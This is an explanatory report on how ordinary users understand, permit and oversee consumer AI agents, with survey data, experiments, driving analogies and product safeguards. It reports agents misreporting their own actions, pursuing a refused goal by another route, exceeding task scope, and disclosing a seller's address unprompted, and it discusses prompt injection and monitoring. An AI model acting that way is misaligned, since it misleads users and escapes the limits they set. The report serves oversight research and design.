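| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming permission requests | 33.6% |
| Approving requests by default | 20.6% |
| Becoming less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
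| Overseeing important or risky work more closely | 70.1% |
| Paying less attention once an agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
| Sometimes skimping on the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
| Refusing ever to grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Refusing ever to grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

The 73% who reported full understanding are probably too confident. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents only partly or not at all, and people tend to overrate their understanding in surveys. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Interviewees were most confident about what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the agent's written reasoning. They were less confident about how an agent chose its next step, when it would ask for permission, or what happened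 to their data.

How closely people checked an agent also depended on the situation. About 77% of respondents looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Time pressure reduced checking. One interviewee with three hours to deliver code said they read none of it, tested that it worked, and sent it out.

These accounts are self-reported and sometimes inconsistent. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. They may pay even less attention than they report, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

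More than half of the practitioners surveyed said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, yet connecting email is popular among consumers who use Muse. The comparison is imperfect, because the practitioners were mostly thinking about coding tools, which rarely need email.

The researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. Software practitioners also have advantages that most people lack, since they can often compare a file before and after a change and restore the old version, while someone whose agent has sent an email can do neither.

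### What the general public knows

There is much less evidence about the general public. There seems to be no public poll on whether people know that an email or web page can contain instructions for their agent. Research on what people think a connected assistant can access is also scarce.

Before the autumn launches, few people thought first of agents when asked about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 29% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind. Agents made up less than 1% of the full list of answers (Pew Research Center, 2026). A first association doesn't measure knowledge, but it suggests that many people will start by thinking of an agent as a kind of chatbot.

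Other polls measure whether people would use an agent rather than whether they understand one. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in April, 56% said they wouldn't let an AI agent shop for them at all, and another 24% would want to approve every purchase. These answers show caution about money, but not whether people know that an agent could also use a card saved in a shop account.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports on a representative survey of 1,503 people in the US from May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and most said it sometimes fails to follow the instructions in a prompt. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking results. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which surveyed 960 people in the US, concludes that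 people can be good at using AI without knowing about harmful ways in which companies develop it.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of people who used chatbots at least weekly, found that most didn't know how the companies used their data or that they could opt out. Some had shared passwords with chatbots.

Two smaller studies looked at agents. People interviewed for *PrivWeb* (2025), a privacy tool for agents that operate websites, had only a vague idea of what such agents collect. One felt that an agent "can crawl all information" in the browser, so users may overestimate an agent's access as well as underestimate it. In *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that would manage people's privacy, several participants were willing to give an agent broad access so that it could manage "everything".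 Others worried that one mistake could spread across all their linked accounts.

### Beliefs that affect oversight

Four beliefs could stop a user from noticing, understanding or preventing an unwanted action. None of the studies measured how common these beliefs are among ordinary users, and the evidence for some of them is indirect.

| Belief | What researchers have documented | What is still an inference |
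|---|---|---|
| The agent will ask first | People want it to ask before sending something, even if they told it to send | They rely on it to ask |
| What is visible is all that happened | People judge agents by what they can see, and beginners miss failures | They think the visible record is complete |
| Permission equals intention | Some professionals found that agents used their access for more than the task | Ordinary users assume an agent will use its access only for the task |
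| A better prompt prevents harm | People blame their wording and change their instructions after failures | They expect good wording to prevent serious harm |

**The agent will ask first.** Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw. One was to have it draft and send an email to a professor, which it did without showing the students the email first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One acknowledged having "prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written" but still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

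This shows what the students wanted, not what they had predicted. Before they started, 15 of the 20 listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. But people who feel that "send it" includes a final review may not think to ask for one. The students were also reacting partly to the version of OpenClaw in the study, which didn't ask before sending. Someone who switches to OpenClaw from a more cautious agent, such as a Dot, could expect a confirmation prompt and not get one.

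Users may also expect that refusing an agent's request will stop it from pursuing the same goal another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex. Codex stopped asking but continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. If the woman refuses to let her agent search her bank transactions for last year's hotel, it may look for the receipt in her email instead. She would need to tell it whether she objected to that one source or to the whole search.

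**Users believe that what they can see is all that happened.** In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 cases, and in about 10% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent hadn't properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

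The researchers then showed scenarios based on these posts to 73 experienced users. Across 23 types of failure, the ones users rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control or taking a major step without asking, tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice. The study did not test whether they would actually notice them. People can't report failures they never saw, so hidden failures are probably more common than such studies suggest.

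Even a harmless hidden action can surprise people. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, OpenClaw wrote a schedule to a file as well as showing it in the chat, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find the file. Professionals seem to know that an agent may not show them everything, since most of those surveyed had doubted an agent's claims. The beginners in Shome and colleagues' study were less suspicious, and many missed errors that happened in front of them. It is unknown whether most consumers would doubt a neat activity record.

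An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than its user wanted. One practitioner asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files. About two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. They may have assumed that an agent, once it had access, would also limit itself to actions that fit the task.

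Some people talk as if what an agent is told to do and what it has permission to do were the same thing. Ma and colleagues quote an OpenClaw user who called its configuration "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". Someone who thinks this way may expect an agent with access to their whole mailbox to open only the emails it needs.

**Some people believe a better prompt prevents harm.** Students in Seymour and colleagues' study blamed their own wording for poor answers, and a participant in Shome and colleagues' study felt that the first prompt had to be "perfect". Mittal and colleagues found a similar pattern after more serious failures. Among people who had experienced the failure in question, changing the instructions made up 36% of the long-term remedies they described, more than any other remedy. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest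 changing the agent's permissions.

The researchers think experienced users choose practical fixes they have used before. Rewriting an instruction is also quicker than finding the right setting, and it often works. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of Reddit failure reports in which agents ignored instructions or departed from a plan fell from 31% to 21%. Agents may be getting better at doing what people ask, but the share could also have fallen because people reported other problems more often.

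But better wording can't protect a user if the agent loses the instruction or follows a stranger's instead. Blaming the prompt may also distract her from a safer fix, such as restricting the agent's access to her card. If the agent books the wrong weekend, the woman might only apologise for being vague and type a more careful request.

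## Which mental models help people oversee an agent

If wrong beliefs about an agent make it harder to supervise, better ones should help, but it isn't obvious which beliefs to teach. Researchers often distinguish between functional mental models, which cover what a system does and how to use it, and structural models, which also cover how it works inside.

The woman planning her weekend by the sea has a functional model if she knows that her agent can read her calendar, that it asks before it pays, and where to find the stop button. To have a structural model, she would also need to know that a language model produces each step from one long stretch of text, that this text includes emails from strangers, and that software shortens the text when it gets too long.

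A structural model looks more useful because it should help her predict problems that nobody has warned her about. If she knows that software shortens the text, she can work out that it may cut her instruction to "book nothing". Sanchez and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who understand a system's inner workings can perform better and transfer their skills more easily. But in one recent experiment, this kind of understanding seemed to backfire.

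### A writing assistant with planted errors

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and asked them to use one to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever a participant pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the letter, which the participant could insert, edit or ignore. The researchers had planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

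Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained that a language model generates the suggestions, that software filters them, and that the words already in the letter affect later suggestions.

The longer video improved people's understanding. For example, 79% of those who watched it knew that software filtered the suggestions, compared with 21% of the other group. Those who watched the longer video also found the assistant easier to use, but they accepted more of its mistakes.

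| Average result | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the assistant answered correctly | 5.2 of 7 | 6.1 of 7 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained an error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Accepted suggestions with an error, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The finished letters showed the same pattern. The grammar checker Grammarly suggested about 1.6 corrections per 100 words for the group that had learned only how to use the assistant, and significantly more for the other group, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

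Both groups did some checking, since they chose suggestions with errors less often than the roughly 40% expected from picking at random. Most participants said they had noticed mistakes. The researchers think the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and led people to trust it too much. They also suggest that people who understood the assistant may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling.

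This result is tentative. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group that had learned only how to use the assistant and 11% of those accepted by the group that had also learned how it worked. The main study was larger but had only 24 people in each group, and its difference in the share of accepted errors wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084).

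Native language may also explain part of the result. Two-thirds of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one. The difference in accepted errors per 100 words was significant (p = 0.015) until the researchers adjusted for native language (p = 0.073). They didn't report the same adjustment for mistakes in the finished letters. The difference in ease of use also missed the stricter significance threshold they had set to account for comparing several ratings.

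Otherwise, the groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and the researchers rated their letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone. People who knew how the assistant worked wrote slightly more detailed instructions to it, which might help with an agent.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explaining how an AI system works makes people worse at supervising it, but it gives more reason to doubt that the explanation will make them good at it.

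A writing assistant also differs greatly from an agent. The participants chose when to ask for help, and every mistake they accepted stayed visible in an unsent draft. An agent's mistake may be in a booking that its user never opens. The explanation had little to do with the errors, because knowing that software filters suggestions doesn't help anyone spot a spelling mistake. But knowing that an agent can treat an email as an instruction might well affect which accounts a user connects.

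### Evidence from driving and aviation

Driving with automation is closer to supervising an agent, because the driver has to notice a problem and step in before it does harm. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) tested 78 drivers in a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead.

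The researchers gave people a short quiz and recruited those who did well or badly. They taught the low scorers only how to operate the controls, and gave the high scorers detailed information about what the system did and where it might fail. On a later test, the better-informed group answered 92% of the questions about the system's limitations correctly, compared with 47% for the other group.

In one scenario, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle. The cruise control didn't detect it, so the participant's car sped up towards it. Five drivers in the less-informed group hit the motorcycle, compared with two in the better-informed group. Across three situations that the system couldn't handle, drivers who understood it better kept further from the obstacle. When they switched the system off, they also tended to do so sooner, although this difference fell just short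 of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. Eighteen of the 39 better-informed drivers had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three of the other 39. Some of the benefit may have come from this experience rather than from what the researchers taught them.

What drivers learn may matter as much as how much they learn. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) compared two training videos against no training in a simulator study of 40 drivers. One video covered many situations in which the car's assistance systems might fail. The other used two examples to emphasise that the driver was still responsible.

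Drivers who had watched the video about responsibility took over earlier than the other two groups when a collision became possible. Before any sign of trouble, they also took 65% fewer long looks at a distracting task than drivers who had learned about limitations, and 75% fewer than untrained drivers. They weren't more likely to take over, but drivers took over in 250 of the 291 events analysed, which left little room for improvement. With only 13 or 14 people in each group, the exact size of these benefits is uncertain.

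Other results show that people can learn about a system without supervising it better. In two experiments with 60 people each, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025) found that every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge, but none clearly improved their decisions about when to switch the system off. Everyone in these experiments received some training, so the results don't show how untrained drivers would have done.

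The evidence from aviation is less direct. Rismani and colleagues point to decades of safety research on how operators' understanding affects their control of complex systems. One study they cite, by Silva and Hansman, examines accidents and incidents in which pilots misunderstood what the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was doing. These cases show that a mistaken belief can be dangerous, but not how much explanation would prevent one. Pilots also get far more training than anyone is likely to get before using Muse.

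These findings are easier to reconcile given what people were taught. The better-informed drivers in Gaspar and colleagues' study knew where the cruise control failed. The drivers who took over earliest in DeGuzman's study had been reminded what their own job was. Participants in the writing experiment had learned how the assistant produced its suggestions, which was less relevant to catching its mistakes.

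People who use an agent probably benefit most from knowing where it fails and which decisions are still theirs. Knowing how the agent works helps when that knowledge explains one of those failures. For example, a user can manage without knowing what a token is, but she needs to know that a stranger's email can change what her agent does.

A user may learn some of this through practice. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* found that drivers understood adaptive cruise control better as they gained experience with it in a simulator. But an agent's user could learn more slowly, or become confident for the wrong reasons, because she may never see an email the agent shouldn't have sent, whereas a driver can usually see when cruise control fails to slow the car.

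### Five ways to think about an agent

Most people are more likely to compare an agent to something familiar than to memorise a list of its weaknesses, and the way others describe a system can influence how much they trust it. Autonomous Vehicle International reports an experiment in which 90 people drove the same vehicle. Researchers told half of them that its assistance system was called "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. They told the others that it was called "DriveAssist" and put more emphasis on its limitations and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterwards, and some were overconfident. Because the two groups also received different training, the result doesn't show how much the name alone mattered.

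None of these experiments tested comparisons for AI agents. The table is therefore an argument about what the woman would probably do if she relied on just one of the five comparisons.

| She thinks of the agent as | Granting access | Giving the instruction | Approving or interrupting | Checking and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine that may be wrong | Gives it little thought | Types a short query | Treats a prompt as another result to click | Checks facts against another source |
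| A capable assistant who needs supervision | Shares whatever a person would need | Explains her plans and preferences | Watches closely at first, then less | Asks the agent to put things right |
| A stranger holding her keys | Connects as little as possible, for a short time | Reveals little about herself | Refuses anything unfamiliar | Disconnects accounts and looks for damage |
| A contractor with a written brief and a spending limit | Connects only what the job needs | Writes down the dates, budget and conditions | Signs off the plan and each payment | Compares the result with the brief |
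| A machine with a stop button | Connects it for the job, then disconnects it | Chooses the settings and starts it | Stops it if something looks wrong | Stops it before inspecting the damage |

Someone used to chatbots may think of an agent as **a search engine that may be wrong**. This works well while the agent is looking for hotels, because the user would compare the price with the hotel's own website and might discover that the "beachfront" room is a mile from the sea. But searching for a room doesn't book one, so thinking of the agent this way gives the user no reason to consider permissions or actions that can't be undone. The user might tap "Allow" on a payment, expecting to see another page of details.

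She would also misunderstand hidden instructions. She knows that a website can contain false information, but she wouldn't expect one to make a search engine send an email, so she might check the agent's answer carefully but never look in her sent mail. This model is safest for an agent that can search the web but has no access to her accounts.

Thinking of the agent as **a capable assistant who needs supervision** would help her write a better instruction. She would explain what the weekend is for, mention that her friend hates long drives, and ask to see the dates first. She would also accept that supervising it is her job, much like the drivers who watched DeGuzman's video about responsibility.

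However, a human assistant would use judgment that an agent may lack. If he came across a medical letter while looking for his employer's hotel receipt, he would probably stop reading. He would also normally recognise a forged instruction. If an email apparently from the hotel asked for copies of her recent messages, he would find that strange and ask her about it, whereas an agent might send them. Someone who expects human judgment from an agent may connect her whole mailbox and rely on the agent to handle it sensibly.

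She may also expect the agent to remember instructions as a person would. A human assistant told "never book a non-refundable room" will probably remember it next month, and several months of good work are a fair reason to check on him less often. An agent can lose such a rule during a long task, as Summer Yue's did, and its promise not to repeat a mistake may not affect what it does later.

She would be much more careful about access if she pictured the agent as **a stranger holding her keys**. She would lend it one key for one afternoon, then ask for it back. For the trip, she might let the agent see when she is busy, give it a separate email account, and not share her payment card. She would also think about everything each key opens. For example, someone with access to her main inbox could reset the passwords to other accounts.

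These limits help against hidden instructions even if she has never heard of them, and they rule out some irreversible actions.

But the stranger comparison is a poor guide to where the danger comes from. A user might relax because she doesn't consider Meta or OpenAI a stranger, even though a hostile email would come from someone else. Revoking the agent's access also doesn't erase what it has already saved in conversations and memories.

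Constant suspicion also causes problems. If every approval prompt looks like a threat, a user may refuse useful steps, get tired of reading the prompts, or even give up on agents. In an earlier online study by DeGuzman, two people who had never used driver assistance said after watching a video about its limitations that they wouldn't use it at all.

If she thought of the agent as **a contractor**, she would write something like: "Two nights next month, under $600 including the train. Refundable rooms only. Show me the dates before you look for hotels, and get my approval before you pay." She would connect her calendar but not her files, because a contractor fitting a kitchen doesn't need to open the filing cabinet. She would approve the dates and the payment, and could later compare the booking with her request.

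The contractor model also gives her a simple rule about hidden instructions: only the client can change the job. If the agent tells her about an email from the hotel requesting a scan of her passport, she can see that this wasn't in her brief. But she can't assume the agent will follow the rule.

The brief can give her too much confidence in other ways. A contractor who ignores it may lose his fee or have to pay for the damage, but if an agent ignores it, she may have to pay for the damage herself. Her spending limit is only an instruction unless the product or the card enforces it. Yan's results on standing rules suggest that writing the brief doesn't replace reading the prompts.

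Thinking of an agent as **a machine with a stop button** avoids some of the mistakes that come from imagining a person. Nobody expects a machine to recognise a forged instruction or keep a promise. Anyone who reaches the controls can operate it, which is a reasonable way to think about prompt injection. Someone using this model would find the stop button before starting the agent, and would press it instead of typing "please stop".

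Treating an agent like a household machine with a stop button has limits. Pressing the button doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and the user has to notice a problem before she can press it. Agents are also less predictable than most household machines. She may expect an agent that has booked three trips correctly to handle the fourth the same way, or assume that refusing one action will stop it from trying another.

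Someone who wants to remember only one of these models should probably choose the contractor. It gives her something useful to do at all four points, much of it before the agent starts work. She should add one lesson from the machine model and use settings, not just the brief, to protect anything she couldn't bear to lose. When a product prompts her to connect another account, the model of the stranger and the keys may be more helpful.

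Researchers could test this choice by repeating Yan's simulated day with people who had each read one of the five descriptions. They could count how much overreach each group blocked and how many useful actions it refused. Without the second count, the stranger description might look best only because it led people to refuse everything.

### Whether design matters more than beliefs

How well people supervise an agent may depend more on the product's features than on their mental model of the agent. In Rismani and colleagues' study, both groups felt a strong sense of control over their letters. They attributed this mostly to what the assistant let them do, such as ask for suggestions when they wanted them and reject the ones they didn't like. The researchers argue that designers may support users' control better by improving such features than by explaining how the system works.

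That argument rests on interviews about how people felt, which don't show that those features helped them catch mistakes. Both groups felt in control, although one accepted more errors. Still, a button that rejects a suggestion is useful to everyone, including people who never watch a video.

Research on driving strengthens the objection. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods when they supervise automation, and that their minds wander when the task is monotonous. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a paradox in partly automated cars, which require constant attention from drivers while giving them much less to do. A correct mental model doesn't remove this problem, because the woman could understand prompt injection well and still approve the fortieth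 prompt without reading it.

But beliefs can still make a difference when the product helps people pay attention. Every driver in DeGuzman's simulator study had a system that warned them when they looked away from the road for too long. Those who had watched the video about responsibility still took over earlier than the untrained drivers. On average, the system missed about 39% of the long glances that should have triggered its visual alert. Training might have helped less with a more reliable system.

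What people believe about an agent also affects whether they use the controls a product offers. A woman who thinks of her agent as a search engine may never look for the setting that gives it read-only access to her email, even if it is easy to find. If she thinks of it as a contractor, she may want it to read only her travel emails, but ChatGPT doesn't let her limit it to one Gmail label.

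## What advice can achieve and what products must do

Official advice on agents is to connect them to less, read each prompt, review old permissions and look through sent mail. Research on earlier security advice suggests that most people will do only some of this, often for good reasons.

### Why people ignore security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made an economic case for ignoring advice in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Advice protects a few people from an attack but takes time from everyone who follows it. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow therefore uses more time than it can save.

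The same calculation applies to approval prompts. Suppose one user in 20 makes a mistake each year that takes five hours to sort out. The average loss per user is 15 minutes a year, or about 2.5 seconds a day. In Yan's simulated day, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. Spending that long on even one prompt a day would take more time than it saved. Spending two minutes once to change a permission setting would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about an eighth of those mistakes.

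These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out money, privacy and harm to other people, such as the gym member whose place Andrew's agent cancelled. Still, they suggest that advice should favour one-time steps over daily ones.

Advice also competes with other advice. For *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online* (2017), Reeder, Ion and Consolvo asked more than 200 security experts for their top three tips for people who aren't good with technology. They gave 152 different tips, and the researchers concluded that the experts lacked a consensus.

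Redmiles and colleagues found similar results for advice on the web. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), they identified 374 recommended behaviours in 1,264 documents, then had 1,586 users and 41 experts rate them. The experts considered 89% of the behaviours effective and placed 118 of them among the top five things people should do.

Advice on agents starts from a better position, because all nine official warnings compared earlier tell people to restrict access. But the lists are getting longer. Spain's guide has ten points, and on 4 December the consumer site Tom's Guide published *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*. Someone who has time for only one or two steps needs to know which matter most.

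### Whether training changes what people do

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taught people about the risks of agents and then measured how they supervised one. The closest is an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, in which people who learned how a writing assistant worked accepted more of its mistakes, though that result was tentative.

A large trial of phishing training gives some idea of what advice can achieve. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) describes ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Training shown right after someone clicked a phishing link also made very little difference, and most people spent hardly any time on it.

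Phishing training depends on people noticing something rare in the middle of a busy day. Advice to read every approval prompt depends on the same thing and may work about as badly. Advice on permissions could work better, because people can follow it while connecting an account, when they are already looking at the settings. Nobody has tested this. Researchers would have to check a month later which accounts people had connected. A quiz wouldn't be enough, because drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiments learned more without clearly making better decisions.

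### The case for teaching users

One view is that users have to learn to limit and supervise their agents, whatever companies do, mainly because some of the relevant facts are known only to the user. For example, no safety system at Meta or OpenAI could detect that a seemingly free weekend is the birthday of a user's mother if the user never wrote it down.

Users may also have to manage risks that companies haven't resolved. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that the industry hasn't fully dealt with prompt injection. OpenAI thinks users should be able to decide whether to accept the risk of certain network features. That respects people who understand the risk, but users can't learn from a label how likely an attack is or what they could lose, and OpenAI has far more information about both.

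A third reason is that a user can disconnect her bank account today, while redesigning the product may take months. And someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no company to set the limits for her.

### The case for safer products

The opposing view is that companies should make agents safe for people who never read any advice. eSafety calls this "safety by design". When eSafety released its position on generative AI, its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, warned that harms would get worse unless industry built in safeguards from the outset. The recommended measures included testing systems by trying to make them fail, getting informed consent for data collection, offering real-time support, and outside audits of the product.

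eSafety wrote that position about sexual images, bullying and other harmful content. eSafety's *Tech trends and challenges* dates it to August 2023 and, as of April 2026, listed no statement on agents. Audits and hostile testing would suit agents well, but the measures don't cover default permissions or ways to undo an action. Even eSafety left something to users, recommending that they find out what personal information a service takes from the open web and then protect it.

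Browser warnings provide good evidence that design can lead people to safer choices even when explanation fails. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues redesigned the page that Chrome displayed when a connection might be insecure. They failed to make the warning well understood, but nearly 30% more users chose the safe option. The researchers attributed this to a design that steered people towards that option. A "Deny" button that is easier to tap than "Allow" uses the same idea.

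Companies can also spend sums on safety that no user could afford. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, says Meta pays up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection affecting a single user. He also admits that when Meta's staff first let the agent run unattended, it "didn't always work out as planned".

### A survey that supports both

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that people must stay involved in security decisions but that current products make this too hard. It reviews 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026, and sorts the safeguards into five kinds.

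| Safeguard | Products that had it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 of 21 | They tend to widen with each "always allow" |
| Approval while the agent works | 15 of 21 | People get tired of the prompts |
| Rules the user writes | 14 of 21 | Precise rules are hard to write, and plain-language ones depend on the agent obeying |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 of 21 | Users have to think about where each piece of data came from |
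| Automatic checks against the user's request | 0 of 21 | Users can't see the checks or tell why they blocked something |

The researchers take the two zeros as a sign that companies have learned from experience to rely on people. But companies might rely on people for other reasons, since an approval prompt is easy to build and moves some of the responsibility to the user.

The last zero may also depend on which products the researchers chose. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025), Google described a separate model that checks whether each action serves the user's goal and can block it. Automated checks have since become more common. Muse has one called Sentinel, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a Dot acts.

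In Anthropic's test, automated review stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which casts doubt on the survey's claim that people are the more reliable judges. The survey argues more convincingly that a better model can't supply information the user never gave. It cites an experiment in which letting agents ask questions improved their success on programming tasks by up to 74%.

Some of the researchers' proposals would help a home user directly. An agent could look for gaps in a request before it starts, while the user is still thinking about the task, instead of interrupting her later. The product could also tell her when her "always allow" choices have added up to much more access than she first granted. By the researchers' count, only two of the 21 products let anyone narrow an agent's limits. They haven't tested these proposals with users.

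The two positions conflict less if companies and users divide the work. Companies should handle whatever is the same for almost everyone, such as hiding passwords from the agent, making it resist hidden instructions and having it stop before a payment. Users are then left with the decisions that depend on their own lives, such as which accounts to connect and which weekend is really free.

### What current agents ask and what they limit

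The table compares four consumer agents, based on their makers' descriptions and press accounts. The Chrome entry dates from December 2025, so Google may have changed the product since.

| Agent | Left to the user | Limits the company describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Dots | Choose apps, write Custom Rules, follow the activity view | Research in the background can't send email or change anything in connected apps, and the user must take over to change a password or move money |
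| Meta's Muse | Choose what it may read and change, respond to requests, review the record | Muse never sees real passwords or card details, can't override Sentinel, and needs approval for each purchase |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Choose folders, watch for suspicious behaviour | It can reach only folders the user has chosen, and another model reviews actions in auto mode |
| Google's agent in Chrome | Follow a log of its work, pause it or take over | It can use only websites related to the task, and must ask before it signs in with a saved password, pays or sends a message |

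All four companies now describe limits that work even if the user isn't paying attention. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK* lists the limit on background research, which matters because a Dot looks for ways to help without being asked, when its user is least likely to be watching. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta requires separate approval for each purchase Muse makes, even if the shopper has connected the store and saved a card.

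Keeping credentials away from the agent may be the most useful default, because it requires no effort from the user. Techlicious reports that Muse can sign in to a website or complete a purchase without seeing the password or payment details. Digital Matters' *How to Set Up a ChatGPT Dot* (2026) explains that a Dot can't use the sign-ins in its owner's personal browser, because its cloud browser has its own sessions.

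Companies are less reasonable when they ask users to watch for signs of an attack. When Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, it told people to monitor the agent for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Simon Willison objected that this was unfair to people who aren't programmers. He had a point, since nobody can spot invisible text by watching the agent.

Defaults matter most for people who never open the settings. For apps connected to ChatGPT, the default permission is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI says actions such as sending a message, deleting a file, making a purchase or sharing health information may need more review. This is a sensible distinction, although "may" leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. A user who keeps the default will probably get few approval prompts while ChatGPT reads her mail.

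OpenAI has a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which tightly restricts how ChatGPT interacts with outside systems. Its restrictions are deterministic, so they don't depend on a model's judgement. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode launched on plans for businesses, schools and healthcare providers, where administrators could switch it on. Those organisations are more likely than a household to have someone who already understands the risk.

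Home users instead get Custom Rules. KBY Technologies suggests adding a rule that a Dot must ask before it sends, buys or deletes anything. Such a rule is worth adding, but OpenAI presents Custom Rules as a way to set preferences, so users shouldn't expect one to restrict a Dot as reliably as withholding a permission would.

Companies can also train models to be cautious. In its rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI's models are supposed to consider which actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. This can protect people who write vague requests.

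### An unexpected visitor

A sale on Facebook Marketplace shows how an agent can cause trouble despite these limits. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Matt Robb used Muse to handle a listing and didn't realise that a buyer was coming to pick up the item. According to screenshots Robb posted, Muse had negotiated and agreed a price with the buyer, given out Robb's address and arranged the pickup.

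Meta was investigating when Sood wrote the article, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on approval it already had. If it exceeded its permissions, the product failed. If it had approval, Robb probably didn't understand what he had agreed to, and the product hadn't explained it clearly.

The rule about purchases couldn't have helped, because Robb was selling. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, says Sentinel stops Muse before high-risk actions such as transferring money, buying something or sending an email. Software may rate a chat message containing a home address as much less risky, yet Robb could hardly take it back. "Always show me a message before you give anyone my address" would have been a good instruction. Few people would think of it before their first sale, but a company that sees thousands of sales can make it the default.

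### Rewriting "keep a human in the loop"

The common advice to "keep a human in the loop" doesn't specify what the human should do. The table turns it into steps for the woman planning her weekend by the sea and lists the product feature each step depends on.

| Decision point | What she does | What the product needs |
|---|---|---|
| Granting access | Connects her calendar and a second email account, both read-only, and leaves out her main inbox | Separate permissions to read and to change things, which the email or calendar provider enforces |
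| Giving the instruction | Writes the budget and "refundable rooms only", and asks to see the dates before the agent looks for hotels | A plan screen that holds the task until she accepts, and storage for her conditions outside the conversation |
| Approving | Checks who gets the money, the full price, the dates and the cancellation terms, and taps "Deny" if any is missing | A card that takes these details from the actual booking and does nothing until she answers |
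| Interrupting | Tries the pause button on a harmless task first, and uses it whenever something looks odd | A pause control on her phone that works without the model's cooperation |
| Checking and repairing | Looks at the booking, her calendar and her sent mail the same evening, and cancels a wrong room before the deadline | A record that the software keeps independently of the agent, with cancellation deadlines and a link to each booking |

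The first and last steps take a few minutes each, and she has to set up access only once. She has to read carefully at the approval step, which people do badly when there are many prompts. On this trip she should need to approve only the hotel and the train.

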